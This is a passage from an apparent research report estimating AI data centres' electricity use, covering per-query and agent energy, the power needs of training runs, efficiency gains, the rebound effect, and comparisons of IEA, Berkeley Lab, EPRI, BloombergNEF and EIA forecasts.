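The last step applies only if the 1.9 GW covers computing equipment alone. Epoch AI puts a 90% chance on this, partly because technology companies usually quote power this way and partly because a figure that included cooling would imply surprisingly few chips. If the figure does include cooling, the whole site uses 11.7 TWh and the computing equipment about 9.7 TWh. The size of the grid connection also depends on what the figure covers, since 1.9 GW of computing equipment at a PUE of 1.2 needs about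 2.3 GW.

Power utilisation is at least as uncertain. If it is between 60 and 80% and PUE is between 1.1 and 1.3, the equipment-only reading gives 11 to 17 TWh a year.

These figures don't measure OpenAI's electricity use in 2025, because the company reached 1.9 GW only at the end of that year. If its capacity grew from 0.6 GW at a constant percentage rate, it averaged about 1.1 GW over the year. At 70% utilisation, its computing equipment would have used about 7 TWh. For a company growing this fast, multiplying year-end capacity by a full year's hours would overstate energy use by about two-thirds.

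### What the split changes

*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI sites affect power systems, reports that training and inference need comparable amounts of power. If so, the split between them has little effect on total energy, according to Chen and colleagues' equation. Suppose training chips average 80% of full power and inference chips 60%, which are illustrative values, and OpenAI has 1.9 GW of computing equipment.

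| Share of capacity used for training | Average power utilisation | Energy per year, before cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 65% | 10.8 TWh |
| 50% | 70% | 11.7 TWh |
| 75% | 75% | 12.5 TWh |

Moving half of all the chips from inference to training raises energy use by only 15%, while OpenAI's capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. An error in forecasting total compute therefore affects the energy forecast much more than an error in forecasting the research share.

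The split between training and inference has a larger effect on the hourly pattern of electricity use. A big training run keeps thousands of chips at or near their rated power for days or months, so its hourly demand resembles a steady industrial load. Demand from customer inference rises and falls with the working day and the week, and jumps when an event sends users to chatbots.

A developer can flatten that pattern by training when customers are asleep, as Anthropic reportedly does. In the earlier example of a developer that buys enough chips for the daily peak, customers use only 55% of the chip-hours. If idle chips draw 22.5% of full power, the site averages 65% of full power. Filling the quiet hours with research raises that average to nearly 100%, so the site uses about 50% more electricity without raising its peak.

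Within a minute, training draws power less steadily than inference. The chips in a large training run have to stop together to exchange results or save a copy of the model, so power can fall from almost full to idle within seconds and recover just as fast. Power traces in Mughees and colleagues' review show these repeated drops for training and irregular bursts for inference. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 H100s, which would draw about 23 MW with their servers. If all of them went idle at once, demand would fall by 17 to 19 MW. Demand from a 1 GW run that behaved the same way would fall by 750 to 800 MW, unless batteries and other storage at the site absorbed the change.

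Some of the largest swings in data centre demand, however, were unrelated to what the chips were running. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia caused many data centres to switch to backup power at once, cutting demand on the grid by about 1.5 GW. A similar fault in July 2026 cut demand by more than 3 GW. Protective equipment inside the data centres caused both drops, and it would have reacted to the faults in the same way if the servers had all been running inference.

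Where a developer can put its chips depends on how much they have to communicate. A training run has traditionally needed one large networked cluster, while inference can be spread over many smaller sites. This difference is shrinking as training spreads across sites too. Google has trained Gemini models across several metropolitan areas, and EPRI cites reports of training clusters whose buildings are 15 to 50 miles apart.

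A developer can delay training more easily than a customer's request. Mughees and colleagues describe live inference as practically impossible to postpone. However, EPRI quotes a US Department of Energy report that describes inference as the more flexible of the two, because a company can send requests to a site where the grid has power to spare. These claims can both be right, since one is about delaying work and the other is about moving it to another site, which requires unused chips there.

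Pausing a training run costs far more than the electricity it saves. OpenAI's 2025 spending works out to roughly $13 billion per gigawatt per year, or $1.5 million per gigawatt-hour. At an illustrative electricity price of $60 per megawatt-hour, pausing a 1 GW run for an hour would save at most $60,000. Any payment for pausing would have to cover the difference, plus the value of finishing the model before a competitor does.

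For all of these effects, the type of calculation matters more than its purpose. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training, experiments and inference each took roughly a third of AI's power. But developers also use inference for reinforcement learning and to generate synthetic data. No customer is waiting for the results, so a developer could pause that work or spread it over several sites. If research comes to consist mostly of AI agents running experiments, as some forecasts suggest, devoting a larger share of compute to research could make AI's electricity demand more flexible.

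### Energy per request

Estimates of the energy behind one chatbot answer used to vary widely. A 2023 calculation put it at about 3 watt-hours (Wh). In June 2025, Altman gave 0.34 Wh for the average ChatGPT query, without explaining what he had counted. Google then published the first detailed measurement from a large commercial service. It measured the power used by the machines that serve the Gemini app and found that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*).

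The AI chips account for 0.14 Wh of that. The rest goes to the servers' ordinary processors and memory, spare machines kept ready for surges, and cooling and other site needs (about 0.02 Wh at Google's PUE of 1.09). Many earlier studies used a narrower method that mainly counts the active AI chips, which would have put the same prompt at 0.10 Wh. Google left out training, users' devices and the networks outside its data centres.

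Multiplying the median energy per prompt by the number of prompts doesn't give the total energy used. If 90% of prompts used 0.24 Wh each and 10% used 4.7 Wh each, the median would still be 0.24 Wh, but the average would be 0.69 Wh. Google's median also covers only text prompts.

Longer reasoning and agents raise energy use far more than any of these details. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates and adjusts them to include the servers and the site's overhead but exclude spare machines, training and hardware manufacturing.

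| Task | Energy (Wh) |
|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 |
| One generated image | 1.2 |
| Question about a long document | 2.9 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 |
| Prompt of about 100,000 tokens | 40 |
| Short video clip | 124 |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 |
| One session with a coding agent | 321 |
| A developer's full day with coding agents | 2,150 |

The figure for a short chat answer is fairly reliable, since five independent estimates for ordinary chatbots agree within a factor of 1.8. The figure for reasoning is much less reliable, because it ranges from 1.1 to 34 Wh and nine of the ten estimates behind it come from a single modelling study. The figures for coding agents come from a few analysts who multiplied their own token counts by an assumed energy per token.

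Token counts are an especially unreliable guide to the energy agents use. A coding agent calls its model dozens of times, and each call includes the history of the task so far. The system saves, or caches, much of its earlier work on that history, so rereading it takes less energy, but still some. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) separates cached tokens from new ones and estimates about 25 times as much energy for a set of coding work as EcoLogits, a common estimator, does. Starting each task with an empty history would cut the paper's estimate by about 60%. For a short chat prompt, though, EcoLogits gave 1.83 to 6.95 Wh, far above Google's measurement, so no single correction would fix it.

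Direct measurements of agents' energy use come mostly from small models running on local hardware. *AgentStop* (2026) measured about 3.0 Wh for each coding task that an agent failed to finish, compared with 0.35 Wh for a failed web question-answering task. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) recorded 42 to 102 Wh per attempt at a set of power-engineering problems. The device drew only about 30 watts, but the agents ran for a long time, including time spent waiting for simulations. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared querying a model directly with using teams of one, two and four agents, and found that adding agents generally uses more energy.

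Bahi gives a rule for converting these numbers into grid demand. If a billion people each use E watt-hours a day, their average draw is E/24 gigawatts.

| Daily use by each of a billion people | Average power |
|---|---|
| Ten short chat answers | 0.14 GW |
| Ten reasoning answers | 2.0 GW |
| One task given to a coding agent | 6.3 GW |

The rule also suggests that longer tasks, images and spare capacity for busy hours, rather than short answers, take up most of the capacity OpenAI uses to serve customers. If half of its 1.9 GW served customers at 70% power utilisation and a PUE of 1.2, that would be enough for about 56 billion short answers a day at 0.34 Wh each, or more than 60 a day for each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

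OpenAI's researchers already seem to use far more electricity than Bahi's developer. In late August 2026, the median researcher's daily use of coding agents would have cost a customer about $600. If serving costs were 15% of the price and an H100e-hour cost $2, that would be 45 H100e-hours, or very roughly 40 kilowatt-hours a day. Bahi's figure for a day's work is 2.15 kilowatt-hours. The comparison depends heavily on the 15% assumption, but the gap would still be wide even if that assumption were far off. An estimate based on an ordinary developer's usage logs could therefore soon be out of date.

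### The largest training runs

The largest training runs matter to utilities because they can concentrate a large load in one place. EPRI estimates that the largest runs in 2025 drew 100 to 150 MW, compared with 22 MW for GPT-4 a few years earlier. It projects 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. These figures are peak demand for the whole site, including cooling.

The projection comes from a simple relationship:

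growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in duration × growth in energy efficiency)

Training compute has grown about fourfold a year. Each year, runs have become 26% longer and chips have become up to 40% more efficient, so power should have grown by a factor of 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3, a year. This is close to the factor of 2.2 Epoch AI found in historical data. For the years to 2030, EPRI assumes that each year compute grows 4.2-fold, efficiency improves by 33 to 52%, and duration increases by only 10 to 20%. Under these assumptions, power grows between 2.2-fold and 2.9-fold a year.

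Competition gives developers a reason to keep training runs short. Many runs already last about 100 days, and a developer that takes much longer may be overtaken by a competitor that starts later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI has calculated that, for this reason, no run should last more than 14 or 15 months. To do the same training in half the time, a developer needs twice the power but uses the same energy. Competition over release dates can therefore put more strain on a local grid without adding to the year's electricity use.

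EPRI gives a base of around 100 MW for early 2025, but its range for 2030 corresponds to a base of about 80 MW, the value of its fitted trend at the time. The largest actual run, for Grok 3, drew about 150 MW. Starting from 150 MW, the same growth rates would give roughly 8 to 31 GW by 2030. The top of that range seems implausible, since EPRI doubts that even 10 GW will be feasible by then.

Growth in the largest known training runs has since slowed. According to Epoch AI, the largest publicly known run in mid-2026 was still Grok 4's, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest run had grown 4.2-fold a year from Grok 3, released in February 2025, it would have reached about 3×10²⁷ FLOP by then. Developers may have completed larger runs without disclosing them. They may also have put the extra compute into experiments and reinforcement learning, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-5.

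The sites are ahead of the forecast. New Carlisle already has about 1.1 GW, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* now describes SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest AI data centre. A developer could therefore attempt a gigawatt run before 2028, though a run need not use a site's full capacity. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that frontier runs would need 5 GW by 2027, but this looks doubtful because outside forecasts put the company's total at only 5 to 6 GW at the end of 2026.

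A training run also uses less energy than its peak power suggests. Training Grok 3 at 150 MW for 120 days would have used at most 0.43 TWh, about 4% of what OpenAI's end-2025 computing equipment would use in a year. After the run, the owner uses the chips for other work because they cost too much to leave idle, so the site keeps drawing power.

### How fast efficiency is improving

Chips, buildings, software and models all become more efficient, at very different rates.

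| What improves | Annual gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic per watt, GPUs in general | 26% | 47 chips, 2010–2023 |
| Arithmetic per watt, leading AI chips | 40% | Nine widely used chips |
| Site overhead | about 3% | Average PUE fell from 2.2 to 1.55, 2010–2022 |
| Compute needed to train a language model of given quality | about 3-fold | Estimate for the past decade |
| Energy of the median Gemini prompt | 33-fold | One year to May 2025 |
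| Price of inference at a given quality | 9-fold to 900-fold | Depends on the level of quality |

The chip, building and training figures come from EPRI, the Gemini figure from Elsworth and colleagues, and the price figure from Epoch AI.

Recent chips fit the slower rates for hardware fairly well. Nvidia's B200 does 62% more arithmetic per watt than the H100 of two years earlier, a gain of 27% a year. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic in training could double efficiency once more, and EPRI spreads that doubling over five years to get its upper figure of 52%. Buildings have much less room for improvement. Google's PUE is about 1.1, so removing all overhead would cut its electricity use by only about 9%.

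The gains from software and models are far larger but harder to interpret. Elsworth and colleagues credit Google's efficiency work for the 33-fold fall, which implies that the median prompt used about 8 Wh a year earlier. But the median can also fall because users ask for different things or because the app sends more requests to a small model. Prices are an even less direct measure of efficiency. *The Price of Progress* (2025) fits an exponential decline to the price of reaching a given benchmark score and uses that price as a proxy for efficiency, but a price also falls when a developer accepts a smaller profit. Multiplying the rows of the table together would double-count better chips, because the Gemini and price figures already include them.

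New hardware has also increased inference capacity by more than it increased computing power. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could support about 1.8 times as much work by agents as a year earlier. If computing power per watt rose by a third over the same year, agentic inference capacity per watt rose about 2.4-fold.

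Tests on particular systems show even bigger gains. An Artificial Analysis benchmark replays real coding-agent sessions and counts how many agents a system can run at once per megawatt of measured power. Nvidia reports that on one of the benchmark's workloads, its GB300 system runs up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its older H200. By comparison, the closely related GB200 has only about 1.8 times the H200's 8-bit speed per watt. Nvidia chose which result to advertise, so 20-fold is close to a best case. But much of the advantage is probably real, because linking 72 chips together removes delays that greatly slow large models.

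Converting tokens into electricity at last year's rate would therefore greatly overestimate electricity use, but assuming that electricity use would fall as fast as energy per token would probably underestimate it by even more.

### The rebound effect

When something becomes cheaper to use, people use more of it, and the extra use offsets part of the saving. If an improvement lets each unit of electricity do g times as much work, and the cost of that work falls in proportion, electricity use changes by a factor of

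g^(ε − 1)

where ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when cost falls by 1%. Suppose efficiency doubles. With ε at 0.5, electricity use falls by 29% instead of by half. With ε at 1 it stays the same, and with ε at 1.5 it rises by 41%.

The formula suits better software and models, which save both hardware and power by needing fewer chip-hours per answer, but not a chip that only uses less electricity. At $60 per megawatt-hour, electricity is only about 3% of the $13 billion a year that OpenAI was paying per gigawatt. Halving it would make compute less than 2% cheaper, which would hardly increase use.

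Efficient chips cause a rebound mainly because of how developers buy compute. A developer that has secured a 1 GW site will usually fill it. If next year's chips do 40% more arithmetic per watt, the developer gets 40% more compute and the site uses as much electricity as before.

A fixed budget has nearly the same effect. EPRI notes that computing power per dollar improves by about 30% a year and computing power per watt by about 40%. A developer that spends the same amount every year therefore gets 30% more compute each year, and the power needed to run it falls by only 7%. If the developer bought the same amount of compute as the year before, the power needed would fall by 29%, so the extra compute cancels three-quarters of the saving.

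Competition gives the developer a reason to keep that budget. In the Tullock contest for a $1,000 billion prize, two firms spend $250 billion each, whatever chips cost. If chips become twice as efficient per dollar, one firm could cut its spending to $125 billion and get the same compute as before. But if its rival still spends $250 billion, the rival gets twice as much compute, and the first firm's chance of winning falls from 50% to 33%. The first firm would save $125 billion but lose $167 billion in expected prize money.

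OpenAI's record fits this account. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's power capacity tripled each year while its computing power grew about fourfold, so it added power even as its chips became more efficient. But the numbers would be the same if OpenAI would have quadrupled its compute each year however efficient chips were, and better chips only reduced the power it needed. In that case there would have been no rebound. To tell which explanation is right, we would have to know how much compute OpenAI would have bought if chips had not improved.

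OpenAI reports its compute in gigawatts, and Anthropic announced its Amazon deal the same way. A company that sets its targets in gigawatts will use any improvement in chips to get more compute from the same power, at least until it renegotiates.

EPRI reports that across the industry, better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year for a decade, yet training compute has still grown about fourfold a year. In early 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed that it could match some American models with about a tenth of the training compute. Every large US cloud company then announced higher AI spending for the year. Many of them had other reasons to spend more, so the timing alone doesn't prove that DeepSeek's efficiency caused the increase.

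Anthropic is a more informative example because its cost of serving tokens grew far more slowly than its revenue in the first half of 2026. Its total compute spending still grew about fourfold over that period, and most of the increase seems to have gone to research. A study of token demand alone would miss this kind of rebound, because the compute saved on serving customers was used elsewhere.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, expects efficiency to increase demand. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar (2026) describes a cycle in which better hardware and models lead to better products, more use and further improvement. OpenAI also believes it would have grown faster with more compute, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*. Its evidence is that its capacity rose alongside its revenue, which grew from $2 billion in 2023 to more than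 $20 billion in 2025. But rising revenue also pays for capacity, and a company that has to justify enormous purchases has a strong incentive to say that capacity drives revenue.

Other evidence suggests a weaker rebound. Anthropic estimates that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million. If that figure accounts for the extra use that lower prices encouraged, use did not rise enough to offset the lower prices, and ε was below 1 in the short run. Customers may need longer than a quarter to find new uses for cheaper tokens.

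The rapid growth in demand for tokens doesn't show whether the rebound is strong either. Epoch AI found in 2026 that demand was growing faster than supply, which is consistent with a strong rebound. But models also became more capable, so customers would have wanted more tokens even at constant prices. The supply estimate is also rough, because Epoch AI modelled it by assuming that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's computing power, served a single open model.

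Efficiency could also reduce electricity use if performance reached a plateau where larger models were not much better. EPRI points out that better algorithms would then bring developers to that plateau sooner, though it saw little sign of one in 2025. Developers that reached it would have less reason to use the savings for larger training runs, even under strong competition.

Physical constraints also limit the rebound. When developers can't get more chips or grid connections, an efficiency gain can't raise electricity use above what their existing sites can draw. In the short run, better chips will most likely provide more compute for about the same electricity. Over several years, higher revenue from that compute can pay for new sites, which can raise electricity use above what it would have been without the improvement.

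To convert a forecast of FLOP into power, forecasters have to divide by the expected gain in arithmetic per watt. They should leave that gain out if they start from the gigawatts that developers have ordered, because developers will use it to fit more computing power into the same sites.

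## Projections of data centre electricity demand

Most published projections of data centre electricity demand cover everything data centres run, including email, payments, video and company software as well as frontier AI. Some are for the world and others for the United States, and they measure either energy in TWh or capacity in GW. Even projections of US data centre energy use in 2030 range from about 380 to 840 TWh, compared with roughly 190 TWh in 2024.

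### The main projections on one footing

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation, publishes the most widely used world figures. Its 2025 base case projected that data centres would use about 945 TWh in 2030 (The Star, *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030*, 2025), up from 415 TWh in 2024 (NS Energy, *Energy and AI key findings from the IEA*). The agency's 2026 report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, barely changed the 2030 figure, putting it at 950 TWh, or about 3% of the world's electricity, according to the IEA's summary, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

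The most detailed US estimate comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre. The newest edition of its *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) puts data centres' electricity use at 649 TWh in 2030. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) gives a range of 380 to 790 TWh, and S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* gives 728 TWh. BloombergNEF, an energy research company, forecasts capacity instead, and its *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) puts it at 118 GW in 2030.

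| Source | Covers | Starting level | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2025 edition | World | 415 TWh (2024) | 945 TWh |
| IEA, 2026 edition | World | 485 TWh (2025) | 950 TWh |
| IEA, 2025 edition | US | not given here | about 430 TWh |
| Smith and colleagues | US, without cryptocurrency mining | 192 TWh (2024) | 649 TWh (521–843) |
| EPRI | US, with cryptocurrency mining | 177–192 TWh (2024) | 380–790 TWh |
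| S&P Global | US | 366 TWh (2025) | 728 TWh |
| BloombergNEF | US | 47 GW (end of 2025) | 118 GW |

The starting levels differ almost as much as the forecasts. S&P Global's figure for 2025 is nearly twice Berkeley Lab's for 2024, a larger gap than one year's growth can explain. S&P Global includes cryptocurrency mining in its capacity counts, which may account for part of the difference. The two forecasts for 2030 are only 12% apart, but S&P Global expects US use to double in five years, while Berkeley Lab expects it to more than triple in six.

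BloombergNEF's forecast of 118 GW is hard to convert into energy use because the result depends on which kind of capacity it resembles. Smith and colleagues assume that data centres use on average about half of the grid capacity they request, so their 649 TWh requires 148 GW of connections. At that rate, 118 GW would use about 520 TWh. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence* (Blanford, Wilson and colleagues) instead counts the capacity of the computing equipment. It gives 56 to 132 GW for 2030, at 6 to 6.8 TWh per gigawatt. At that rate, 118 GW would use 700 to 800 TWh. BloombergNEF's forecast could therefore be either below or above Berkeley Lab's.

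Percentages of national electricity use are also hard to compare, because they rest on different national totals. Smith and colleagues equate 649 TWh with 11.8% of US electricity in 2030, using a forecast of about 5,500 TWh from NERC, the organisation that oversees grid reliability. EPRI's 790 TWh is 17% of a total of about 4,650 TWh. Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh would be 14% of EPRI's total.

All of these totals include uses other than AI. EPRI estimates that AI accounts for 15 to 25% of US data centre electricity today. The IEA reports that electricity use by AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for all data centres, and projects that AI-focused use will triple by 2030. If EPRI's US share also held for the world, AI used 73 to 121 TWh in 2025. Tripling would bring that to between 23 and 38% of the IEA's projected total for all data centres in 2030.

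Berkeley Lab's figures imply that AI accounts for a much larger share of data centre electricity use in the United States. When Smith and colleagues assume 15% fewer AI chips, total use in 2030 falls by 10.8%, so servers with AI chips must account for about 70% of the total. AI probably explains most of the gap between Berkeley Lab's projection and the IEA's. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about shipments of servers and AI chips.

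### Forecasting from chip shipments

Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab take market researchers' figures for shipments of servers and AI chips, assume that an AI server lasts five years, and estimate how many machines are still running. They multiply that number by average power per machine, then by PUE to account for cooling and other overhead. In their reference case, annual shipments of AI chips rise from about 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030* reports that the IEA also relies on near-term server shipments.

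This method avoids double counting, because a chip can be in only one place. But manufacturers' orders extend only six months to two years ahead, so the market researchers have to estimate the rest. Between recent editions of one dataset, the forecast number of AI chips shipped in 2030 fell by as much as half while forecast revenue rose, because the industry was moving to fewer, larger and more expensive chips. Smith and colleagues also count every custom AI chip, such as Google's TPUs, as if it were in the United States, although Google runs some of them abroad.

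The power calculation may be a larger source of error than the chip count. Smith and colleagues use a formula equivalent to

average power = rated power × [u × b + (1 − u) × i]

where u is how heavily the server computes, b is the share of rated power it draws when busy, and i is the share it draws when idle. For 2030 they set i at 20%, and u at 80% for training and 20% for serving users. They assume that training takes a fifth of AI servers' power, so u averages 32%. If busy servers draw their full rated power, an AI server averages about 46% of it.

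EPRI's earlier white paper put the figure at around 70%, which would raise AI servers' electricity use by half. Smith and colleagues assumed 40% utilisation for inference in their previous edition, then halved it to 20% after industry experts told them that operators keep many servers in reserve for peak hours. They acknowledge that nobody has verifiable data. Setting both idle power and inference utilisation at 30% raises their forecast from 649 to 782 TWh, more than any other single change they tested.

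Forecasters who estimate demand from chip shipments also have to assume that buyers can power the chips. In BloombergNEF's new scenario, which uses a forecast of AI chip sales, the world adds 325 GW of data centre capacity between 2023 and 2033, including 207 GW in the United States. The US figure is 63 GW more than BloombergNEF expects the country to build by then. The difference would disappear if companies bought fewer chips, retired old ones sooner or installed more abroad.

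### Forecasting from planned projects

BloombergNEF's main forecast and EPRI's scenarios start from lists of data centres that developers are building or planning. EPRI then assumes that a certain share of each group will be running by 2030.

| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | None | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
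| High | All | All | 30% | 17% |

The scenarios mainly reflect uncertainty about which proposed projects will be built, not about how many people will use AI. They work best a few years ahead, because large sites take years to build and planners know about them in advance. EPRI's projections stop at 2030 because later growth will depend on projects that developers haven't announced yet, and a longer-range forecast that left those out would be too low. Near-term forecasts would be too high if they counted every announced project.

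A new site fills with servers over several years, and EPRI reports that its peak demand is usually well below its stated maximum. A forecast that adds a site's full capacity in the year it opens would therefore overstate its early electricity use.

### Extrapolating demand

Other forecasters choose a growth rate and apply it to recent use. Chen and colleagues did this for Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and Apple. They assumed that the companies would expand their sites by 15, 25 or 35% a year, then adjusted for each company's share of AI work. They project that electricity use will rise from 118 TWh in 2024 to between 239 and 295 TWh in 2030.

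Extrapolation needs little data, but its results depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. Starting from 192 TWh in 2024, US data centres would use 444 TWh in 2030 at 15% annual growth, 732 TWh at 25% and 1,162 TWh at 35%. The calculation does not include supply limits, and there may not be enough chips or sites to reach the highest figure.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, projects as far as 2050. It assumes that the number of AI servers will grow exponentially until at least 2040, according to the American Public Power Association. The EIA's *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026) projects that servers alone will use 446 to 818 TWh in 2050, not counting cooling. The lower case assumes that extra efficiency gains after 2040 cut servers' average power by 10% every three years, or about 30%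 by 2050. The higher case leaves out those gains and assumes that AI servers make up a larger share of the total.

In its *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), the EIA describes these cases as what could happen under stated assumptions rather than as forecasts, and warns readers not to treat its baseline as the most likely case.

### Duplicate and speculative requests

A developer looking for a site often asks several utilities for power and builds wherever it gets the best offer. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this as sensible risk management for the developer but a serious problem for planners who add the requests together.

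Suppose ten developers each want one 500 MW site, and each applies to four utilities. The utilities' lists of requests add up to 20 GW, but the developers intend to build only 5 GW. If every utility assumes that half of its requests will go ahead, their forecasts still add up to 10 GW. No utility can correct the error from its own list, because it can't see the applications made to other utilities.

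Xie and colleagues compare the queue of data centres waiting for grid connections with the queue of new power plants, where less than a quarter of wind, solar and storage projects have historically reached operation. The completion rate for data centres may be higher or lower, but the comparison shows why a queue can't serve as a forecast. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could together need 50 GW, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. That is 5 GW more than the country's peak demand.

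A project that isn't a duplicate can still be speculative. BloombergNEF found that companies that had never built a data centre announced 52 of the 100 largest US projects, with a combined 87 GW. Even experienced developers are attempting much larger projects relative to what they have built before. Among those 100 projects, the typical one was 8.7 times as large as anything its developer had delivered by the end of 2025, compared with 2.1 times in early 2015. Real projects can also overstate demand, because data centres often request larger grid connections than they initially need, according to the IEA.

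Chip sales provide a check on project-based forecasts because duplicate applications don't inflate them. BloombergNEF's chip-based scenario for 2030 is 42 GW higher than its project-based forecast, according to Utility Dive, even though the scenario covers only AI servers. If the chip-based scenario is right, duplicates are unlikely to be the main error in the project-based forecast. But the scenario also depends on a prediction of what customers will buy, and the same enthusiasm could have inflated both figures.

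### BloombergNEF's revisions

BloombergNEF has raised its forecast of US data centre capacity in 2035 about two and a half times in 15 months.

| Published | Forecast for 2035 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | about 78 GW | |
| December 2025 | 106 GW | +36% |
| July 2026 | 194 GW | +83% |

The December increase came mainly from early-stage projects, according to Energy Connects' *What AI Bubble?* (2025). BloombergNEF had added nearly 150 projects to its list in a year. BloombergNEF's *AI and the Power Grid* reports that almost a quarter of these were larger than 500 MW, more than twice the previous year's share.

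By July the list had grown by another 101 GW, which BloombergNEF gives as the biggest reason for the second increase in its forecast. Utility Dive reports that the list now includes more than 70 projects of at least a gigawatt, a size that BloombergNEF's analysts had considered large only a year earlier. BloombergNEF also found that developers were finishing projects faster, so it expects more of the list to be built before 2035. US capacity at the end of 2025 was 47 GW, 16% more than BloombergNEF had forecast, but this accounts for only about 6 GW of the 88 GW increase.

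The forecast for 2035 rose by almost as many gigawatts as the project list did. That increase looks high for a list with so many first-time builders, although faster construction would raise the forecast even if the list stayed the same. Companies other than the four largest cloud and internet firms take 8.4 years on average to plan and build a site, so one that starts in 2026 would finish around the end of 2034. BloombergNEF expects these companies to own 138 GW of the 194 GW forecast for 2035. The forecast therefore depends heavily on projects now at an early stage, from the least experienced developers.

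BloombergNEF's forecast for 2030 is better supported, though it also rose by 52%, to 118 GW. That is more capacity than its December forecast for 2035.

Forecasts that rely on shipments changed far less. The IEA's world figure for 2030 rose from 945 to 950 TWh. Berkeley Lab's 2024 edition gave a US range of 325 to 580 TWh for 2028, according to Mercom India's *US Data Center Electricity Demand Could Triple by 2028*. The lab's new estimate of 464 TWh is close to the middle of that range. EPRI, which counts projects, raised its forecast by about 60% over a similar period and gave the surge in projects as the main reason. Much of the change in project-based forecasts was in what developers had announced, so those revisions alone could wrongly suggest that expected electricity use had nearly doubled.

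### How data centres can grow fast while national use grows 2%

The EIA's near-term forecasts of total US electricity use look modest by comparison. In September 2026 it expected use to grow by a little under 2% a year, from 4,195 TWh in 2025 to 4,270 TWh in 2026 and 4,349 TWh in 2027, as the Arizona Daily Star reported. In October it forecast growth of 2.2% and 1.6%, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026).

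Data centres' electricity use can grow quickly while national use grows slowly, because data centres are still a small part of the total. If they use 6% of the country's electricity and their use grows 20% in a year, that adds 1.2% to national use. All other use then has to grow by only about 0.9% for the total to grow by 2%.

Berkeley Lab's forecast is hard to reconcile with the EIA's. Berkeley Lab has data centre demand rising from 192 TWh in 2024 to 464 TWh in 2028, or about 25% a year, which would add 133 TWh over 2026 and 2027. The EIA's September forecast has total US electricity use rising by 154 TWh over the same two years, so all other use would have to stay almost flat. The EIA also expects the commercial sector, which includes most data centres, to grow by 3.7% and then 2.8%. That sector uses roughly 1,500 TWh a year, so it would add only about 100 TWh. The EIA must therefore expect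 slower data centre growth than Berkeley Lab does. The IEA's forecast of 430 TWh in 2030 fits the EIA's better, because steady growth to that level would add less than 70 TWh over the two years.

The difference would become visible after 2027. Berkeley Lab's estimates for 2028 and 2030 imply that data centres alone would add more than 90 TWh of demand each year, or about 2% of national use. EPRI accordingly projects that total demand will grow by 2 to 3.6% a year. NERC's forecast for 2030 implies growth of about 5% a year from 2024, including a 24% rise in uses other than data centres, which looks high compared with the other figures here.

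The EIA's long-range cases are much harder to reconcile with Berkeley Lab's. REGlobal reports that the EIA projects national growth of 0.9 to 1.6% a year to 2050. Berkeley Lab estimates that servers and storage used about 65% of US data centre electricity in 2024. At that share, they would use around 420 TWh in 2030, close to what servers use in 2050 in the EIA's lower case. One of these projections is probably far off, but it isn't yet possible to tell which from the short-term forecasts.

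Near-term forecasts also change. In July, the EIA forecast US power use of 4,399 TWh in 2027, according to Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026). By September, its forecast was 50 TWh lower. That cut is almost as large as the growth in data centre use that Berkeley Lab projects for a year. Texas had paused connections for new data centre projects by September, which may explain part of the cut. Weather also affects the forecasts. The EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) for November projects that growth in electricity generation will slow from 2.7% in 2026 to 1.2% in 2027, partly because the agency expects a milder summer after a hot one in 2026.

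### What happened to earlier forecasts

Forecasters have badly overestimated computers' electricity use before. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills claimed in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity, and that the digital economy could take half of it within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Berkeley Lab found that the estimate of current use was about eight times too high, so the forecast started from the wrong baseline.

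US data centres used about 60 TWh a year between 2014 and 2016, according to Berkeley Lab's 2024 report, as quoted in Green Risks (2026). Use had grown very little for several years, even as people moved their photographs, films and office work online. Better servers and the move from small server rooms to large, efficient cloud sites had offset nearly all of the electricity needed for the extra computing.

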